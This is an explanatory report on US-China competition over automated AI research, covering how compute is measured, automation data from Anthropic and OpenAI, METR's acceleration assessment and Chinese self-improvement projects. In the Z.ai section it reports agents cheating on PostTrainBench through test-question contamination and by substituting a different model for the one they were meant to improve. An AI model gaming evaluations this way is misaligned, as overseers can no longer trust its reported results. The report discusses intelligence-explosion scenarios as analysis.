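# US-China competition over automated AI research, and how far access to compute decides who leads

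## The question and the terms it needs

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research behind it. That research runs on specialised chips. The industry calls this resource compute, a term that covers both the hardware and the calculations it performs. Since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *AI chips*, a page of findings from the research institute Epoch AI.

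If AI does AI research, the side with more chips can run more AI researchers, and run them faster. They build better AI systems, which then do better research, so a lead in hardware could become a lead that nobody can close. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) gives the popular version of this argument, that the first country or company whose AI can improve itself leaves its competitors behind for good. Some of the strongest advocates of restricting chip sales to China now use this argument.

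A company can add an AI researcher without hiring anyone, by running another copy of a model on more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates how many copies one company could run. OpenAI has enough chips for running models to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which can stand in for one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 20 million researchers. The estimate allows for an error of about ten times in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand people such companies employ.

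That figure holds only if expert-level systems take about as much compute to run as today's, and if all of those chips are used for research rather than for serving paying customers. Still, relative numbers are what matter in a contest between countries. If their models are equally efficient, a country with a tenth of its rival's chips can run a tenth as many automated researchers.

### How companies make a frontier model

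A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token across an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answers a little more likely.

Post-training turns this text predictor into something useful. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They also have it attempt problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems, and strengthen whatever led to success, a technique called reinforcement learning. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that companies had mainly scaled up pre-training until 2023, and that reinforcement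 learning became a second thing to scale in 2024. His example was the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 was essentially a pre-trained model and whose R1, released a few weeks later, added the reinforcement-learning stage.

The training run that produces a finished model can take three months or more, but it uses less than half of the compute that goes into development. Before committing to a large run, researchers test changes to the network, the data and the training method in smaller experiments, keep what works and extrapolate the results to a larger scale. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. DeepSeek said that training V3 cost about $6 million. According to press reports that Amodei could not confirm, the company had 50,000 Nvidia chips, which he estimated were worth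 about $1 billion.

The company then deploys the finished model, and every answer it gives users takes up chip time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides large developers' compute into research compute for experiments that test ideas, training compute for the runs that produce a model, and inference compute for running finished models. An AI system doing research needs inference compute to read, plan and write code, and research compute to run its experiments, and both come from the same stock of chips.

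Better ideas let a developer get more from the same stock of compute. Amodei uses the term "compute multiplier" for any improvement that gives the same result for less money. With a multiplier of 2, a developer reaches a given score on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. In early 2025 he guessed that such improvements came to about a factor of four a year. In his account, companies spend the savings on more capable models because those are worth so much, so demand for chips has grown along with efficiency.

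### What an H100-equivalent counts and what it misses

An AI chip is a processor designed to do vast numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which make up most of the work of training and running a neural network. Nvidia sells most AI chips, while Google, Amazon and China's Huawei design their own. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

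AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, multiplies the number of chips by their speed relative to the H100. It measures speed as the peak number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that AI developers now favour. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. For 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) converts an estimated 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips into 460,000 H100e.

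The H100e rates chips by their processing speed on paper and leaves out memory. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Washington think tank IFP, treats Nvidia's H200 as an H100 with more memory. The two chips have the same processing speed, but Epoch AI lists 141 gigabytes of memory for the H200 and 80 for the H100. Both count as one H100e, although the H200 is better at running large models, because much of the time spent running them goes to fetching numbers from memory.

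A large training run uses thousands of chips, so the chips also have to exchange data, and programmers have to get the whole system to work. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, compared Huawei's hardware with Nvidia's on these points. Nvidia's B200 was about three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C in arithmetic, and moved data from memory at 8 terabytes a second, compared with 3.2 for the 910C. Huawei's system for linking chips had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Developers complained that Huawei's software was buggy, badly documented and often crashed, while Nvidia had refined its CUDA software for more than fifteen years. In DeepSeek's tests, a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with the roughly 77% used in the conversion above. At the lower rate, the same 600,000 chips would be equivalent to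 360,000 H100s.

So a tally in H100e probably overstates the performance of China's domestic chips, and it seems to understate what the newest Western chips add. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute on the older measure grew 2.6-fold. Automated researchers are AI agents, so the choice of measure affects any forecast of research based on chip counts.

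A national total is also a weak measure because it includes compute that the leading developers don't use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that these developers together probably account for less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest serves other companies and other purposes, and a government that wanted it for research would have to find a way to redirect it.

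### From automated research to an intelligence explosion

Automated AI research means AI systems doing AI research and engineering, either with people setting goals and reviewing the results or with no people involved. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, lists some of the tasks involved, including finding optimisations in complicated software, designing and testing training experiments, and building the interfaces through which people use a model. Ball argues that a great deal of this work is software engineering, which AI models already do well.

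Automated AI research may lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The classic statement of the idea dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Chan and colleagues use the phrase for an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

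In a software intelligence explosion, automated research improves software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. This version gets most of the attention because it could happen quickly. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware requires factories that take years to build. Nobody gains chips in a software explosion, so for compute to decide who leads, the side that starts with more would have to turn that head start into better software before the other side can build, buy or rent more hardware.

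Automation need not lead there. Ball describes one future in which progress only speeds up along familiar lines, so that outsiders hardly notice, and another in which the nature of the technology changes. He does not claim to know which is coming. One reason for doubt is that scaling has steeply diminishing returns. By his rough rule, ten times the compute raises a system's reliability from 90% to 99%, and the next tenfold increase raises it only to 99.9%.

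### How the claim entered US-China politics

The chip restrictions came before the argument that now supports them. In October 2022 the United States introduced its first broad export controls on advanced AI chips, which require a licence to supply China with the chips or the machines that make them. Nvidia responded with slower versions for China, the A800 and H800, which the US government banned a year later. Nvidia then sold the weaker H20 from February 2024 until new restrictions in April 2025. The government partly loosened the rules later that year.

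Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, connected the rivalry to self-improving AI in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness. He wrote that if an intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of months could be militarily decisive, because months might separate human-level AI from AI far beyond it. He also wanted the lead for safety, since a country well ahead would have room for pacing, which means slowing frontier development to gain time for safety work. But he did not expect chips to hold China back. He thought China had a good chance of making adequate ones in large numbers within a few years. He also thought electricity would limit the largest data centres, and that China builds generating capacity much faster than the US. He had the most confidence in the American lead in algorithms, but thought Chinese spies could easily steal them. They might even steal a finished automated researcher,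 which China could use to start its own intelligence explosion.

Days after DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed investors, Amodei, who runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips. American companies would certainly have them, he wrote, and only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting them too. If the controls worked, the United States and its allies would have such systems to themselves for a while. Since AI can help make smarter AI, he thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", though he added that nobody could be sure the American monopoly would last. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of runaway automated research in which an American company's larger stock of chips keeps it ahead of its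 Chinese rival.

By mid-2026, AI companies in both countries were talking about AI that improves itself. Anthropic announced that it was getting closer to recursive self-improvement and called for the option of a temporary global pause. Chow reports that critics dismissed this as marketing. In China, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, had told officials and investors in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year.

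On the American side, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest models, Nvidia supplies most of the chips, and SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data centre. China's main developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu, along with smaller firms such as MiniMax and Z.ai. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and the Shanghai manufacturer SMIC makes most of them.

### The links in the argument

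For a compute advantage to settle who leads, and to settle it for long, six claims have to hold together:

1. Automation is happening: AI systems already do a real share of AI research, and the share is growing.
2. Automated research needs compute, both to run the AI researchers and to carry out their experiments.
3. Research labour cannot replace research compute. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution. Above 1, the two replace each other easily; below 1, whichever is scarcer limits progress.
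4. Advantages compound. This depends on the returns to research effort, written r, which measure how much software improves for a given proportional increase in total research effort. If r is above 1, fully automated research speeds itself up.
5. China cannot get the chips, whether by making them, buying them, smuggling them or using remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre abroad without importing them.
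6. Copying cannot close the gap. Followers can learn from published work, steal secrets, or use distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The usual yardstick is the capability gap, the number of months Chinese models take to reach the level of the leading American ones.

The claim that labour cannot replace compute is in tension with the claim that advantages compound. If compute is irreplaceable, chips matter a great deal, but millions of AI researchers would have to wait for compute to run their experiments, and software progress might never become explosive on a fixed stock of hardware. Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data this way for the case in which useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they must. An American lead that depended on chips would then last as long as the hardware gap did.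 If labour can easily replace compute, an explosion is more likely, and a country with fewer chips is more likely to be able to start one, though it would begin with fewer AI researchers.

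## How far American companies have automated their research

Outsiders cannot easily check whether AI systems already do a substantial share of AI research, because a few companies hold most of the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both published internal measurements in 2026, but each company chose what to measure and used its own AI models for part of the measuring.

Nearly all of the numbers are about coding agents, which are language models that can write code, run it, read the error messages and try again without waiting for a person at each step. In March 2024 Anthropic's model Claude could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later it could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Those task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, and are the lengths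 at which a model succeeds half the time.

### Code and research at Anthropic

The simplest measure of automation is the share of code that AI writes. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its agent Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is probably an undercount, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other software that generates code automatically.

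In another test of research ability, Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so nobody should expect a real training run to go 52 times faster, but the comparison between models still holds.

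In another experiment, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

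Claude looks weaker at deciding what to try next, which, unlike both exercises, has no score that a computer can calculate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. However, that sample included only moments when the researcher had room to do better. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

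In September Anthropic introduced a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything with no person involved. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, and none had reached AL5.

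Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. It used its own models to produce the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work and the lack of a standard method.

The jump is probably also large partly because of how the index counts tasks. A task adds to the 26% only once it moves from AL3 to AL4. If a lot of work was already close to that threshold in February, a modest improvement in Claude would have moved much of it across within a few months. The index is good evidence that Anthropic's staff now hand over whole tasks where they used to hand over pieces, but poor evidence that Claude contributes 26 times as much as it did in winter.

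About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in interactive sessions worked six hours that month for every hour that employees worked.

### Where OpenAI's agents succeed and fail

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, declared the goal met and gave March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. By mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of its human researchers. Until June, the agents' total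 working time had been less than the humans'.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, estimates how often agents complete, unaided, the tasks that researchers give them. It groups the tasks by how long a person would need for them. From March to October, the estimated share completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

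Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

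Better models may not explain the whole rise. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Delegating more of the tasks agents already do well would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved, while delegating harder tasks would make the rate understate their improvement. The September report also showed that agents still needed help, with a person stepping in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

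People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Some of them said they worked out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said they had come up with the main idea themselves, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

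In October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for another three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Hypothetical answers are weak evidence, but these suggest that compute was not the only constraint on the researchers' work.

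Much less is public about Google. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". In May 2025 the company presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best ones. AlphaEvolve sped up one important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened overall training time by 1%.

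### Why a large share can mean a small speed-up

Those two percentages are so far apart because the operation took up only a small part of the training time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. The same law applies to a research organisation.

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, and that AI makes 80 days' worth of the work instant. The other 20 days still pass at human speed, so the project now takes 20 days and goes five times faster. However good the AI becomes at its own part, it cannot beat that figure. If it does its part ten times faster instead of instantly, the project takes 8 days plus 20, and the speed-up is only about 3.6. In general, when AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole goes faster by a factor of

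1 / (1 − p + p/s).

In this formula, p is a share of the time the work used to take, and lines of code don't measure that well. If an engineer types as much as before and Claude adds four lines for each of the engineer's, Claude writes 80% of the code but the engineer has saved no time. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

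Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had long put off that kind of cleanup, so the fixes did not move its research ahead by four years.

The 26% figure is closer to the right input for the formula, but it doesn't give a large speed-up either. If 26% is a share of working time, and the work Claude leads takes people no time, then 74% of the old working time remains and research goes about 1.35 times faster. The true effect could well be larger, since AI also helps with most of the work it does not lead.

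As AI speeds up some parts of research, the slower parts account for more of the work. When engineers at Anthropic began producing more code, code review became a bottleneck, and staff now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

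Amdahl's law also implies that a company could automate more and more of its research with only modest gains in speed, then speed up sharply as the last few tasks were automated. If 80% of the work took no time, research could go at most 5 times faster. At 90% the limit is 10 times, and at 95% it is 20. At present the last tasks seem to be choosing problems and judging results, where Claude and Codex are weakest. It is unclear whether further training will fix that. Anthropic considers it possible but unlikely that scaling up current methods cannot produce such judgement.

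Making researchers several times faster does not make progress several times faster, because progress also depends on compute. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It also estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an effect about ten times larger than the one it saw, which implies people working around 40 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that staff really were 4 times as productive, and guesses that working 5 times faster would be enough to double progress. The speedup needed depends on how well research labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

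### How much faster progress has become

The largest estimates come from the people who use the agents. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

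People can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower, which is a good reason to discount such reports. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had lengthened it by 19%. Today's agents are far better than the tools of early 2025, so the trial doesn't show how much they help. Anthropic also cited a staff survey in its February 2026 report on the risks of its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

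Benchmark scores avoid this problem because they measure the models the research produces. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score on it grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with the companies' new focus on reinforcement learning. Progress can evidently speed up this much for reasons other than automated research, so any later acceleration needs to be checked for such causes.

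The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. If the central estimate is right, a rival still improving at the earlier pace would need about two years to match a year of Anthropic's progress.

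METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had kept growing but no faster than before, so something else must explain the current acceleration. METR attributed most of it to AI, about 80% according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though with a lot of uncertainty. It also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

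This fits badly with Anthropic's estimate that people would have to work around 40 times faster to double the pace of progress. Even in their own generous reports, people claim to work at most 12 times faster. Either progress has sped up less than METR thinks, or faster research labour contributes more to progress than Anthropic assumed.

Anthropic's public position had been more cautious. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which also saw a private version, thought the public one understated the acceleration. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for its acceleration, and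 METR arrived at 1.9 by adding newer, unreleased models, which explains part of the difference between estimates.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make them harder to check. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

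METR also listed ways it could be wrong. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make a normal year look like an acceleration. In the other direction, some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model can do in practice.

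OpenAI has published little comparable data, and what it has published shows a smaller speedup. On its internal version of the Epoch index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch AI's own estimate since late 2024. Both figures appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. The two estimates use different versions of the index and cover different periods, so they don't rule out a doubling at OpenAI. They don't support one either, so for now the case for a doubling rests on evidence from one company.

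Some readers of METR's assessment expect much more automation soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He also notes that AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

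## What Chinese companies and institutes are doing to automate research

No Chinese developer seems to have given an outside evaluator the kind of access that METR had at Anthropic. The evidence from China comes from research papers, company reports published with new models, and announcements to investors. It shows that Chinese groups are automating many of the same tasks as their American rivals, and that a few aim to automate the whole research process. It includes almost nothing on how much faster their research has become.

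### A five-stage scale of self-improvement

In September 2026 researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published a paper titled *The Last AI Built by Humans*. It ranks AI systems by how many decisions about their own improvement they make themselves. From the summaries in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* and in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), the stages are roughly these:

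1. The AI carries out an improvement procedure that people designed.
2. It chooses how to improve itself.
3. It also decides what new information or experience it needs.
4. It keeps adapting after its developer has put it into use.
5. It refines the methods of improvement themselves, and its successors inherit the better methods.

An agent that completes a whole research task from a general instruction rates high on the Epoch AI scale, which Anthropic uses, but it could still be at the first stage of the Chinese scale if people had set the procedure it follows.

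The authors count an improvement only if it lasts beyond the current task and carries over to later systems, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer doesn't qualify. They give no timetable, but they think software engineering has the clearest path through the stages and expect more difficulty in robotics and scientific discovery.

According to CNA, the paper predicts that automation will shorten development and cut labour and computing costs, which would appeal to companies short of chips. But Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that the paper also predicts self-improving systems will need enormous computing power, perhaps so much that developing and testing each successor costs more than the improvement is worth.

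Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AIs generating ever better AIs by themselves is nonsense. Programs that refine themselves in response to feedback have existed for decades, he said, but real recursion would require a system to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Kayla Blomquist of the Oxford China Policy Lab found no practical road map in the paper. Because it describes a gradual handover, she doubts that anyone could clearly identify the last model built by humans.

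### What MiniMax means by self-evolution

MiniMax released M2.7 in 2026 and describes it as the company's first model to take a deep part in its own evolution. In much of the work MiniMax describes, an agent assists a research team. The company had an internal version of M2.7 build a research harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. M2.7 also updated its own memory and wrote dozens of reusable sets of instructions for reinforcement-learning experiments.

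When someone on MiniMax's reinforcement-learning team has an idea for an experiment, they discuss it with the agent. The agent reviews the literature, tracks the experiment's specification, prepares the data and launches the run. It then monitors the results, reads the logs, fixes bugs and submits code changes. People configure the harness, set its goals and join in for critical decisions and discussions. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* describes the company's diagram of this work, in which some phases run without people and others need people and AI together.

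MiniMax says M2.7 handles 30% to 50% of this workflow, but doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure or whether the percentage refers to steps, hours or something else.

In a separate experiment, M2.7 worked alone for more than 100 rounds, trying to make a model better at programming by changing the code around it without altering the model itself. Each round, it studied failed attempts, planned a change, made it, ran the tests and decided whether to keep the change. It found better settings for how randomly the model picks its next token, wrote more specific instructions, and added a check for the model getting stuck in a loop. Performance on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%. On the five-stage scale, this looks like an early form of stage two, because M2.7 chose the changes, but people had set the goal and the procedure.

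MiniMax also tested M2.7 on 22 machine-learning competitions from an OpenAI benchmark, all small enough to run on a single modest chip. It won medals in an average of 66.6% of them over three 24-hour trials. MiniMax reports 75.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 71.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 66.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1. By the company's own numbers, M2.7 was close to the American models of the time at small, well-defined research tasks.

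### Z.ai's self-training plan and DeepSeek's harness

On 13 September 2026, Z.ai said that about 60% of the net proceeds of a US$5 billion fundraising would go to its next generation of GLM models and a "fully self-training system", CNA reports. That comes to a little under US$3 billion, but the sum includes ordinary model development, so it is unclear how much will pay for automation.

The training of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model gives some idea of what a self-training system might do. According to *GLM-5.3*, the company's page for the model, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training. Reinforcement learning on coding problems requires many software environments in which the model can attempt them. SiliconANGLE reports that agents built environments modelled on real software projects and wrote programming exercises for each one. A separate "judge agent" confirmed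 that the exercises were solvable before GLM-5.3 received them. Z.ai also automated how it generates reward signals, the scores that determine which attempts the training reinforces.

The benchmark PostTrainBench tests this kind of research more directly by giving an agent a base model to post-train and scoring the result. GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 and GLM-5.2 scored 31.7. The best score in Z.ai's comparison, which included American models, was 41.8. Agents sometimes cheat on this test. *RSI-Master* (2026) recounts that the benchmark's creators have documented contamination with test questions and agents substituting a different model for the one they were supposed to improve. Z.ai replaced one of the official cheating checks, which raised false alarms, with an AI inspector, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with official ones.

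DeepSeek has disclosed less about automating research. In August it developed a harness that lets its models work through long tasks, run code and operate other software, according to CNA. Research agents need such a harness, but so do office-work agents, and CNA doesn't say how much DeepSeek's own researchers rely on it.

Automated engineering could also get more performance from Chinese chips, whose software has been one of their main weaknesses. A benchmark called AscendGYM measures how well low-level programs can be optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips, similar to how AlphaEvolve optimised one of Google's low-level programs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that tools like this could narrow the performance gap with Western chips, with consequences for export controls.

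### ASI-Evolve, the best-documented project

The most detailed results come from a university group. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi et al., 2026) describes a system that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutes built and applied to model architecture, training data and training algorithms.

The architecture experiment concerned attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. In the standard design its cost grows with the square of the text's length, so text twice as long costs four times as much. Researchers have therefore invented cheaper variants, and the system had to improve on one of them, DeltaNet. Every round followed the same four steps:

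1. The system looks up relevant notes from 100 research papers, together with records of its own earlier attempts.
2. A language model writes a complete new design and explains the reasoning behind it.
3. The system trains a tiny model with that design and tests it.
4. An analyser condenses the logs and scores into lessons for later rounds.

In 1,773 rounds, the system generated 1,350 candidates. Of these, 105 beat DeltaNet in models with about 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Xu and colleagues then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.0% across 16 benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, a leading human design. Its gain over DeltaNet was nearly three times Mamba2's, but still only about one percentage point. One of the five scored below Mamba2.

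The gains in the other two areas were larger. The system devised rules for cleaning a large collection of web text, and models trained on the result averaged 44.1% on 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.2% for models trained on the original text and 42.4% for models trained on the best human-curated collection. For reinforcement learning, the system looked for improvements to GRPO, a widely used algorithm from DeepSeek. After 300 rounds, it had produced three algorithms that did significantly better than GRPO in every domain tested. On one set of competition math problems, the best of them raised the share solved from 20% to 31.7%.

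The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3, and improvements found in small models often shrink or disappear in larger ones. Xu and colleagues also warn that the new attention designs may run slower than well-engineered human ones, because the system doesn't write code tuned to the hardware.

People supplied many of the ideas, too. Xu and colleagues traced the origins of the 105 successful designs and found that nearly half drew on the human literature, about 45% on the system's own earlier trials, and fewer than 7% were novel. OpenAI's researchers similarly credited people with nearly all the central ideas for their latest models. The system found better designs for small models, but it did not improve the language model that wrote those designs.

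### How the evidence compares with American disclosures

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, offer a standard for such claims. They examined 90 studies whose authors describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. They argue that a better final product doesn't show that a system has become better at making improvements. To test that, researchers should give an earlier and a later version of the improving system the same starting point and budget, then compare what each produces. Only 4 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure made this comparison. Just 22% of the 90 studies evaluated at least two reruns of the whole loop, so luck could have contributed to many of the results.

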